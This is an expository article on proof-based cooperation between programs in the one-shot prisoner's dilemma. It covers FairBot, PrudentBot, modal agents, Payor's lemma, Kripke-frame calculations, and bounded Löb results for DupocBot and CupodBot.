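Cooperation between FairBots doesn't depend on how the programs are written. Howard wrote his version of CliqueBot in BASIC, while McAfee specified his in the mathematical language of recursion theory. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) pointed out that these two programs would have defected against each other. FairBots written in the same two languages would cooperate, even if they used different schemes for encoding programs and proofs as numbers.

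Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal systems. This works if the two systems share a core in which Löb's theorem holds, both can prove everything the core proves, and the core can prove this about them. The core can then prove that the two FairBots cooperate, and each program can find that proof in its own system.

Barasz and colleagues gave an extreme example in which one FairBot uses PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA with an added axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but the FairBots still cooperate because both systems include PA.

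Other opponents can exploit the second FairBot, though. One example is a program that cooperates if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise. Assuming PA is consistent, this program always defects, but the second FairBot can prove from its false axiom that the program cooperates. The FairBot therefore cooperates and gets 0. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they disagree about arithmetic, but a FairBot is unexploitable only if its proof system doesn't prove false statements about its opponents.

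### The exchange of source code

One objection is that players hardly ever have reliable access to each other's source code. Companies keep much of their software secret, a player could publish one program and run another, and people have no source code to show. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that a perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial and that the necessary computations might be intractably long. They asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". Governments and corporations might resemble the agents in the paper more closely than individual people do, but Barasz and colleagues did not think the results would be straightforward to apply to them either. They claimed to have shown only that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible.

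LaVictoire and colleagues defended the assumption at more length. Applications of game theory often ignore that agents normally know something about each other besides the rules of the game. Full access to source code is the limiting case of such knowledge, and they thought it a reasonable place to start. They wrote that the results might extend to more realistic agents, which might have only probabilistic beliefs about each other's algorithms, to the extent that deduction remains an important part of how these agents reason.

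This is a good reason to study the limiting case, but we can learn about ordinary agents from it only if a little uncertainty makes only a little difference. Abram Demski, who also worked on decision theory at MIRI, gave a reason to doubt that it does in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025). By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that its proofs of p are reliable, it also proves p. Nothing similar holds for probabilities, since someone can be confident that their belief about p is accurate while thinking that p is almost certainly false.

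Demski concluded that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is very fragile, particularly when agents use proofs to make decisions in general instead of following a fixed rule like FairBot's. The choice between two formal systems can determine whether an agent cooperates, even if the agent trusts both and so shouldn't care much which one it uses.

Oesterheld raised a more practical doubt in the interview with Filan, asking which programs one can really prove things about. Filan thought of the proofs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other. He hoped something like Löb's theorem would still hold for such agents, but said it might not.

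### Payor's lemma

In 2023 Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, published a shorter proof of cooperation that does not use Löb's theorem. It relies on a lemma found by James Payor: if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) explained the lemma by letting x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. He called the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that the group will cooperate if it can prove that it will. The lemma's assumption is then that the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy.

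| Line | PA proves | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If it provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption: if it is provably trustworthy, it cooperates |
| 4 | □x → x | From lines 2 and 3, the group is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | PA has just proved line 4, so the group is provably trustworthy |
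| 6 | x | From lines 3 and 5, the group cooperates |

Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so we could finish the proof there by applying the theorem. The lemma's assumption lets us finish without it, so the proof needs neither the self-referential sentence L nor the fact that provable statements are provably provable.

Critch applied the lemma to three agents in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). Each agent cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy, and the agents may use different proof systems that extend PA. If all three systems prove that the group is trustworthy, all three agents cooperate. This conditional is the assumption in line 3, with □ now meaning "provable in all three systems", so the lemma implies that all three cooperate. Critch counted about six lines of logic in this argument, compared with about eighteen in one that first proves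 Löb's theorem.

Payor wanted a better explanation of why the agents cooperate than the argument from Löb's theorem. He wanted agents to see that mutual cooperation was possible and then choose it. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), he described an agent that cooperates if it can prove "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove about FairBot, which cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with it. The agent therefore provably cooperates, and so does FairBot. Payor's idea was to avoid the circularity of two agents checking each other by letting the agent assume that its opponent's checks will find that it cooperates.

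The assumption doesn't make an agent that follows only this rule exploitable. Whenever such an agent cooperates, it provably cooperates, and it has proved that its opponent will cooperate if it does. Combining the two proofs in PA shows that the opponent cooperates.

A reader of Critch's post pointed out that under these rules, agents would also cooperate if they could prove that no proof of cooperation exists, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The reader asked why anyone would want to be such an agent. Payor replied that, because of Löb's theorem, agents can never prove that no such proof exists. The theorem is therefore still needed to explain why the rule is sensible, even though the proof of cooperation does not use it. Payor came to suspect that his method was closer to Löb's than he had hoped, but later wrote that it still seemed better founded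 in some way he could not yet explain.

According to the LessWrong page *Payor's Lemma*, the lemma might have a probabilistic version, unlike Löb's theorem, and this could allow agents to cooperate without complete certainty about each other's code. Demski also thought the lemma looked easier to generalise, but as of November 2025 he had not found a way to turn it into a general decision procedure for uncertain agents.

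## PrudentBot and the general theory of modal agents

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 points, though it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues regarded this as a flaw and designed PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot but is still unexploitable and cooperates with FairBot and with itself. They also developed a theory for calculating how any two programs of this kind, called modal agents, will play against each other.

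### Whether to defect against CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues argued that we are too quick to picture CooperateBot as a person if we credit FairBot with not exploiting it. They gave a deliberately silly counterexample. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out, and would rather stay at home and infect nobody. The virus has a "choice" too, since it could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. Cold viruses almost never do this. On paper, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates and the host can cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends, but nobody would feel obliged to do so.

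Almost anything from a virus to a government could count as a CooperateBot in some suitably described prisoner's dilemma, so it would be absurd to repay all of them. Barasz and colleagues added that a virus might be worth negotiating with if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. They also pointed out that if the host cared about viruses as much as about friends, the payoffs would no longer be those of a prisoner's dilemma. Both points, they noted, apply far more to people than to viruses.

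The point about caring answers most of the moral objection. Exploiting a trusting person seems wrong because that person's welfare matters, and the payoffs are supposed to include everything that matters to the player. But the example leaves out onlookers. People judge each other by how they treat those who trust them, and programs can do much the same by using an opponent's source code to work out how it would treat CooperateBot. Suppose a program cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot gets 2 against it, and any unexploitable program that defects against CooperateBot gets 1.

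### Two checks in two systems

PrudentBot adds a condition to FairBot's:

```
PrudentBot(opponent's source code):
    if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
    and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 also has the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

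Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. The DefectBot check makes PrudentBot defect against opponents that cooperate unconditionally, such as CooperateBot, which fails the check because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

The DefectBot check needs PA+1 because of opponents like FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that FairBot defects, because it can't prove that any statement lacks a PA proof. But PA does prove that DefectBot defects, so a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates would make PA inconsistent. The axiom added in PA+1 rules this out, so PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects.

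If PrudentBot ran both checks in PA, it would defect against FairBot and against itself. If it ran both in PA+1, it would cooperate with FairBot but still defect against itself. This version would defect against DefectBot because PA+1 cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, but showing that PA+1 has no such proof requires PA+2. The DefectBot check therefore has to use a stronger system than the other check.

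Barasz and colleagues pointed out that if PrudentBot used PA+n with a much higher n to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot, it would cooperate with more programs and be just as safe. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires PA+2. The standard PrudentBot therefore defects against this FairBot, and both get 1, whereas an ordinary FairBot would cooperate with it and get 2. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for the check would cooperate with it too, but would fail in the same way against a FairBot that uses PA+2. Raising n therefore reduces this disadvantage relative to FairBot but doesn't remove it.

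### What counts as a modal agent

FairBot and PrudentBot are both what Barasz and colleagues called modal agents, after modal logic, which studies operators such as □. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent behaves towards it and towards simpler modal agents.

We can write X(Z) for the statement that X cooperates with Z. An agent X is a modal agent if there are a formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

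X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

The formula φ may combine its inputs using □ and the ordinary logical connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if"), but every input must be inside a □. X can therefore respond to a proof that Z cooperates, but not directly to Z's cooperation.

An agent is "simpler" than another if it has a lower rank. An agent of rank 0 considers only how its opponent acts towards it. An agent of rank 1 may also consider how its opponent acts towards agents of rank 0. The agents on any agent's list must have lower rank than the agent itself, which prevents an endless chain of agents defined by reference to one another.

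In the table, ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ ("not □⊥") means that PA is consistent.

| Agent X | X cooperates with Z exactly when | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | 0 |
| DefectBot | never | 0 |
| FairBot | □Z(FairBot) | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □Z(PrudentBot) and □(¬□⊥ → not Z(DefectBot)) | 1 |

PrudentBot's second condition can use PA's box to express provability in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that PA's consistency implies the statement.

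CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a copy with an extra space in its source code. If PA proves that two programs act alike towards every opponent, a modal agent must treat them alike, because everything it can prove about one it can prove about the other.

### Why every match has one outcome

When two modal agents meet, each one's action depends on what can be proved about the other's. This gives a pair of equations, and in general such equations needn't have exactly one solution. For example, p ↔ p is true whether p is true or false, and p ↔ ¬p is never true. Barasz and colleagues noted that van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge had run into this problem with strategies that depend directly on the opponent's output, where many interesting cases had several solutions or none.

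Two theorems of Gödel–Löb provability logic, a system of rules for reasoning about □, show that the boxes remove the problem. By the fixed-point theorem, every equation of the form p ↔ φ(p) in which p appears only inside boxes has a solution that doesn't contain p. By the uniqueness theorem, any two solutions are provably equivalent.

For example, the equation p ↔ □p describes Henkin's sentence, and its only solution is that p is true, as Löb showed. The equation p ↔ ¬□p describes a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, the kind Gödel used in 1931. Its only solution is ¬□⊥, so the sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

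To find out how X plays against Y, we put Y's formula into X's and solve the resulting equation. The formulas may also refer to matches against agents of lower rank, so we solve those first. Ranks are natural numbers, so this takes finitely many steps. The outcome depends only on the two formulas, not on how the programs are written.

Bárász and Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that does all of this. *A primer on provability logic* reports that the program was efficient enough to verify the examples in the paper. Arbital's *Modal combat* uses the term "modal combat" for this whole way of studying the prisoner's dilemma.

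### Calculating a match

The easiest way to work out by hand what modal agents do is to use a Kripke frame, a collection of "worlds", some of which are accessible from others. □p is true in a world if p is true in every world accessible from it. Here we can use worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where only lower-numbered worlds are accessible from each world.

No world is accessible from world 0, so □p is true there for every p, even a contradiction, as though PA were inconsistent and proved everything. World 0 is accessible from world 1, and ⊥ is false in world 0, so □⊥ is false in world 1.

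| Statement | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | false | false | false | false |
| □⊥ (PA is inconsistent) | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ (PA proves that PA is inconsistent) | true | true | false | false |

In reality, PA is consistent and doesn't prove itself inconsistent, so all three statements are false. More such statements have their correct truth values in higher-numbered worlds. An agent's real action is therefore the one it takes in every world above some number. Barasz and colleagues describe this as evaluating outcomes on the assumption that PA is consistent, that PA plus the statement of its consistency is consistent, and so on.

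The worlds also show which system can prove a result. PA proves a statement about a match between modal agents exactly when the statement is true in every world. PA+1 proves it exactly when it is true from world 1 upwards, and PA+2 when it is true from world 2 upwards.

**PrudentBot against FairBot.** This match depends on how FairBot plays against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot in a world exactly when DefectBot cooperates in every lower world. This holds only in world 0, which has no lower worlds, so FairBot defects from world 1 upwards. The statement "if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore true in every world, including world 0, where PA counts as inconsistent. So FairBot passes the DefectBot check in every world.

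Only the condition about the other program's cooperation remains, so each program cooperates in a world if the other cooperates in every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so both cooperate there. By induction, both cooperate in every world.

**PrudentBot against itself.** Like FairBot, PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot in world 0 and defects against it from world 1 upwards, so it passes its own DefectBot check in every world. It therefore cooperates with itself in a world if it does so in every lower world, and by induction it cooperates with itself in every world.

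**PrudentBot against CooperateBot.** CooperateBot always cooperates with PrudentBot, so the outcome depends on the DefectBot check.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA is consistent | false | true | true | true |
| CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | false | false | false | false |
| If PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
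| The statement in the row above is provable | true | true | false | false |
| PrudentBot's action | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |

The conditional in the third row is equivalent to □⊥, so PrudentBot's formula reduces to □□⊥. This formula is true in worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 onward, so PrudentBot defects and gets a payoff of 3. The table also shows that PA+2 can prove that PrudentBot defects, but PA+1 can't.

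These calculations always end. As we move up through the worlds, a statement □p can change only once, from true to false, because a world where p is false stays visible from every higher world. The formulas in a match contain only finitely many such statements, and once all of them have the same truth values in two neighbouring worlds, they keep those values in every higher world.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* shows that the method also works for agents based on Payor's lemma. For these agents, the statement x that the whole group cooperates is equivalent to □(□x → x). x is true in world 0. If x is true in all the worlds below some world, then □x → x is also true in all of them, so x is true in that world too.

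### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

Barasz and colleagues proved that any modal agent of rank 0, meaning one that does not consider how its opponent treats other programs, must cooperate with CooperateBot if it achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot. A modal agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot therefore has to consider how its opponent would treat a third program, even though this seems clumsy.

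Let X be an agent of rank 0 with formula φ, so that X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X)) for every opponent Z. Suppose X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves X(FairBot), so PA does prove it.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X(CooperateBot) ↔ φ(true) | CooperateBot always cooperates with X |
| 2 | X(FairBot) ↔ φ(□X(FairBot)) | FairBot cooperates with X exactly when □X(FairBot) |
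| 3 | □X(FairBot) | PA proves X(FairBot), so it also proves that this is provable |
| 4 | X(FairBot) ↔ φ(true) | From line 2, since by line 3 the input to φ is provably true |
| 5 | X(CooperateBot) | From lines 1 and 4, since PA proves X(FairBot) |

Once PA can prove that FairBot will cooperate with X, an agent X of rank 0 cannot distinguish FairBot from a program that would have cooperated anyway. The two programs differ in what they would do against some other opponent, which an agent of rank 0 does not check.

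The theorem assumes that everyone uses PA's notion of proof. *Yet More Modal Combat* proposes an agent with a weak proof system and a strong one that considers only the match it is actually in. The agent defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with itself, but it cooperates with only some FairBots.

### The search for a best agent

Here are the payoffs of four agents against five opponents. TrollBot, the last opponent, cooperates with an agent exactly when PA proves that the agent cooperates with DefectBot.

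| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | TrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot gets** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **DefectBot gets** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot gets** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot gets** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

PrudentBot has the highest payoff in every column except TrollBot's. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to showing that it is the best agent in some general sense.

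If opponents can be any programs, no program is best. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else. X gets at most 1 against this opponent, while DefectBot gets 3. The economists Luca Anderlini and David Canning had already proved similar impossibility results for players that can read each other's programs.

Such an opponent has to recognise X by its text, which modal agents can't do. But they can recognise X by its behaviour. TrollBot, for example, rewards agents for cooperating with DefectBot, even though defecting is the better move against DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents ever act differently towards some third modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other, because it can test its opponent on the match where the two differ. So no modal agent can do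 at least as well as every other against all opponents, and a useful definition of "best" has to accept that an agent may do worse against some opponents because it played well against others.

Another difficulty is that an agent can be safe against every modal agent and still be exploitable by other programs. JustBot is an example. It cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. This is FairBot's own condition, so the two programs act alike towards everyone. But their code differs, so an opponent could cooperate with FairBot's exact text and defect against everything else. JustBot would cooperate with this opponent and get 0. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents treat it the same way as FairBot. JustBot and FairBot would therefore rank equally under a definition of "best" that covers only modal opponents.

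WaitFairBot shows that every modal agent has limited foresight. It has one version for each number K, which defects in worlds 0 to K. From world K + 1 upwards, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated in every world from K up to the one before. Barasz and colleagues stated that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They left out the proof because of its length, but the reason is clear from how the agents act in these worlds.

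Suppose an agent X settles on defecting against DefectBot by world n, and take a WaitFairBot with K of at least n. In the worlds below K, WaitFairBot acts exactly like DefectBot. X's action in world K depends only on those worlds, so X defects in world K, just as it would against DefectBot. Because of that defection, WaitFairBot never cooperates with X in any world above K.

Using a stronger proof system only moves the problem to a larger K. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 cooperates with the WaitFairBot for K = 0, unlike the ordinary FairBot, but not with the one for K = 1. With "unexploitable" in the sense used here, the PA+1 FairBot is also a counterexample to a suggestion in *Is there only one FairBot?* that every unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself might be FairBot under another description. It meets all these conditions but plays differently from the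 ordinary FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues left open the possibility of a good definition. They thought PrudentBot was in a sense good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, which either ignore predictions altogether or respond to them sensibly. They did not expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, but they had no formal account of "naturally". Such an account will probably be hard to give, because the program that judges its opponents by how they treat CooperateBot is built just like TrollBot, yet its behavior resembles an ordinary concern with reputation.

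They left the definition as an open problem. They also suggested going slightly beyond modal agents, for example with a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent both cooperates with it and is unexploitable. Later work on optimality studied modal versions of UDT. The primer links to several posts on these from late 2014 and early 2015, including *An optimality result for modal UDT*.

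### Games other than the prisoner's dilemma

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition to any game with finitely many players and actions. An agent then has one formula for each action, and exactly one of them must be true. The results are less encouraging than in the prisoner's dilemma.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players toss a coin, they are at equilibrium. If they submit modal agents instead, there is no equilibrium, even if they choose their agents at random. Every modal agent eventually settles on one action as the world number rises. An opponent can choose, in each world, the action that would have won in the world below, so it wins once the agent has settled. If the opponent stops adjusting after some fixed number of worlds, it is a modal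 agent too. With a large enough number, it beats every agent in any finite set, so it can beat any random choice of agents with probability as close to 1 as we like. Either player can do this to the other, so no pair of strategies is an equilibrium. An equilibrium does exist if the agents themselves can choose at random, since each agent can then toss a coin.

Another example raises the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 3 to 10. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium and get 2 each, but the players could do better by taking turns being exploited. If each independently cooperates with probability 4/7, they average about 3.29 each. With modal agents they can average 5 each, because the agents can coordinate on who exploits whom.

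The first player chooses at random between two agents that differ in what they do in world 0. The second player chooses at random between two agents that respond to this difference in opposite ways. An agent's real action is the one it settles on in the higher worlds, so its action in world 0 doesn't directly affect the payoffs and can serve as a signal. In each of the four possible pairings one agent exploits the other, and each player is the exploiter in two of them, so each gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half. Players who choose their agents independently can use the same method to produce any joint pattern of actions in any game.

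This arrangement is not an equilibrium, because the second player could switch to DefectBot and get 10 every time. The post repairs it with an infinite series of agents, each of which also refuses to cooperate with opponents that would exploit the earlier ones. It also proves that a player can get more than 2 in equilibrium only if there is no limit on the rank of the agents that player uses. FairBot is enough for both players to get 2.

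Some difficulties come from the games themselves rather than from proofs. In one example, three pirates each propose a way to divide ten gold coins, and if two of them make the same proposal, it is carried out. Whatever the three do, some pair could gain by agreeing to take the third pirate's share, and the same is true of modal agents acting for them. Barasz and colleagues had also warned that in games with several good outcomes, the counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot do not determine which outcome the players should choose.

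One reader praised the post but called modal combat "increasingly deprecated". He or she preferred to study decision theory with logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

### A machine-checked version

In 2026, A. M. Berns formalised modal agents in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation, ModalAgents, is part of the library Formalized Agent Foundations. Bárász and Herreshoff's program could calculate individual matches, but Lean can also check general theorems, which cover infinitely many agents. Computer checking is useful here because a misplaced box in a formula can change the result.

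*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes ModalAgents as the closest earlier work to its own Lean formalisation. The main difference is that Berns kept the original theory's unlimited proof searches. A real program has to stop searching at some point, and this limit makes PrudentBot's reliance on a stronger proof system harder to reproduce.

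## Cooperation with a limit on the length of proofs

Nobody could run FairBot as Barasz and colleagues defined it, because its search for a proof never ends when no proof exists. To stop in those cases, it would need a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. MIRI acknowledged in *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* that some readers had objected to such methods and doubted whether all the results would hold for finite computations.

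Critch (2016) answered them with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the final version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019). It applies to a FairBot that stops searching at a fixed length of proof. This program now usually goes by the name DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

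```
DupocBot(k)(opponent's source code):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows that
    the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k):
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

DupocBot always stops, because there are only finitely many strings of at most k symbols. It is also unexploitable if its proof system proves only true statements. Against itself, it cooperates when k is large, even though it seems to need a proof that it will find a proof that it will find a proof, and so on, which could never fit into k symbols. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that, of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty asked over several talks, about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

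### The bounded theorem

We write □ₖp for "p has a proof of at most k symbols" and S for the formal system in which the programs look for proofs. Löb's original theorem doesn't apply directly, because it requires □p → p. DupocBot(k) guarantees only □ₖp → p, since a proof longer than k symbols would not make it cooperate.

The bounded theorem concerns a statement p[k] about a number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself". It also uses a function f(k), which gives the limit on proof length. For DupocBot, f(k) is simply k. In the version that Critch and colleagues used, the theorem runs as follows:

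- Suppose that for some number k₁, S proves "for every k above k₁, if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p[k] is true".
- Then for some number k₂, S proves "for every k above k₂, p[k] is true".

The function f must be computable and increasing, and must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of k. A proof about k usually has to contain k written out, which takes about log k digits, so a limit that grew more slowly would be too short for the proof.

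S must also be able to express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations within proofs. Finally, there must be a constant e such that, for any proof of n symbols in S, S has a proof of at most e × n symbols that verifies it. Critch's 2019 theorem also covers systems in which verification requires longer proofs, but the limit f(k) must then grow faster.

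The proof follows Löb's, with a count of symbols added. Let f(k) = k, and let g be a small fixed fraction of k. The self-referential sentence L is now equivalent to "if L has a proof of at most g symbols, then p[k]".

| Line | S proves, for all large k | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □_g L → □ₖ p[k] | A proof of L yields a proof of □_g L → p[k], and checking it yields a proof of □_g L. Together they prove p[k], in fewer than k symbols if g is a small enough fraction of k |
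| 2 | □_g L → p[k] | From line 1 and the assumption that □ₖ p[k] → p[k] |
| 3 | L | Line 2 is equivalent to L |
| 4 | □_g L | A single proof of line 3 covers all large k. Applying it to one particular k adds only about log k symbols, so the result eventually fits into g symbols |
| 5 | p[k] | From lines 2 and 4 |

Lines 1 and 4 hold only once k is large enough for the proofs to fit, which is where the threshold k₂ comes from. Critch explained in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, why he couldn't simply cite the logician Pavel Pudlák's earlier work on the lengths of proofs. The programs often refer to the lengths of proofs about themselves, and most of his effort went into handling this.

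Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, worried that the threshold might be useless in practice. PA cannot rule out "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the threshold were one of these, no program that anyone could run would reach it. But the single proof in line 4 is an actual proof of ordinary length, and in the version of the theorem that Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026, the threshold is an ordinary number, though the theorem does not specify how large.

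### DupocBot against itself

Let p[k] be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself. If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates. S can prove this from the code, for every k at once, so the theorem's assumption holds. DupocBot(k) therefore cooperates with itself for every k above some threshold. Each copy gets a payoff of 2, and two DupocBots form a program equilibrium for the same reason that two FairBots do.

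Critch also proved this for programs with different limits, m and n, when both are above a threshold. Now let p be the statement that both programs cooperate. A proof of p well within the smaller limit gives each program the proof it needs that the other cooperates, so p is again self-fulfilling.

Suppose, however, that m is a million and n has two million digits. If the first program has to write n out in full, it cannot state the claim it has to prove about the second. Critch solved this problem by letting each program's limit grow with the length of its opponent's source code.

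### Programs that do the opposite of what one expects

Critch and colleagues compared DupocBot with CupodBot, which stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CupodBot(k) defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. This makes it FairBot with the two actions swapped and a limit on proof length. It never exploits its opponent, because it defects only against opponents that also defect.

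What CupodBot does can depend on the limit. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten symbols. With a limit of a billion symbols, it finds the proof and defects.

Like the version without a limit, CupodBot defects against its own copy when k is large, even though it cooperates by default. DupocBot, which defects by default, cooperates with its own copy.

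Two other programs look for proofs of conditional statements. One of them, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". For large k, CIMCIC cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot. It is also unexploitable, because if it cooperates, the statement it has proved guarantees that its opponent cooperates too.

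DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection") is meant to avoid being exploited. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues set its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer, but Duclaux and colleagues showed that this is wrong. If DIMCID defects, "I cooperate" is false, so the whole "if" statement is true. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore leads it to defect. By the bounded theorem, it defects against every opponent once k is large enough, so it behaves like DefectBot but uses much more computation.

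Critch and colleagues also considered a version of DupocBot that randomizes its action. It looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, that is at least 80%, or 81% if the choices are independent. The programs still need an exact proof, though the statement they prove is about a probability.

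They valued DupocBot partly for its likely effect on how other programs are designed. DupocBot cooperates with any program that reliably cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify, but not with one whose code is too tangled to analyse within the limit, however cooperative it is. Designers who expect their programs to meet DupocBots therefore have a reason to write code that others can understand.

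### Institutions with public rules

Critch and colleagues meant their programs to represent institutions too, since one company can read another's bylaws. They drafted a "cooperative affidavit" for two institutions that have inspected each other's policies, culture and staff. The document describes itself as evidence that both will cooperate. Members of both institutions can read it, and each institution has a policy of cooperating once it concludes that the other will, so both cooperate. The argument is openly circular, and nothing in the document enforces cooperation. The bounded theorem shows that this kind of circular argument can be valid for programs.

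They concluded that institutions should adopt rules like DupocBot's before they reveal their inner workings. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If their policies resemble CupodBot's, greater openness could lead both to defect.

The comparison with institutions is weakest where it assumes that policies are fixed. A DupocBot must cooperate if it finds its proof, but a board of directors can read the affidavit, believe it, and still vote to defect. Critch and colleagues partly answered this by arguing that players in a single game can reach a Nash equilibrium only if they already understand each other fairly well, and that they could often use the same understanding to reveal commitments instead. This makes it more plausible that institutions could show each other their rules, but they would still need some way to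 bind themselves to those rules.

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues later settled three of them and reduced a fourth to a question about the lengths of proofs.

| | Problem | Answer from Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can a proof that refers to itself as a whole establish Löb's theorem, without the sentence L? | None |
| 2 | When will a population that includes DupocBots evolve to reward cooperation that is easy to verify? | None in general, but they simulated some populations |
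| 3 | What happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot? | DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates |
| 4 | Can two DupocBots run on an ordinary computer, finish, and cooperate? | None |
| 5 | What happens when CupodBot meets CIMCIC? | It depends on an open question about proof lengths |
| 6 | What happens when DupocBot meets DIMCID? | Both defect for large k |
| 7 | Can the bounded theorem be extended to a full provability logic that keeps track of proof lengths? | None |
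| 8 | Can Bárász and Herreshoff's Haskell program be made to calculate the proof lengths that each match needs? | None |
| 9 | Is there a PrudentBot with a limit on its proofs? | Yes, but it may not cooperate with itself |
| 10 | Can a similar program handle a third action that is more tempting and more harmful than defection? | None |

### Swapping C and D

Critch and colleagues considered settling the third problem with a symmetry argument, since DupocBot and CupodBot are mirror images, but they saw a gap in it. Exchanging the letters C and D in the two programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker, and a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about defection.

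Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. The system is PA with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. If we swap the two symbols throughout a proof, it remains valid and its length doesn't change.

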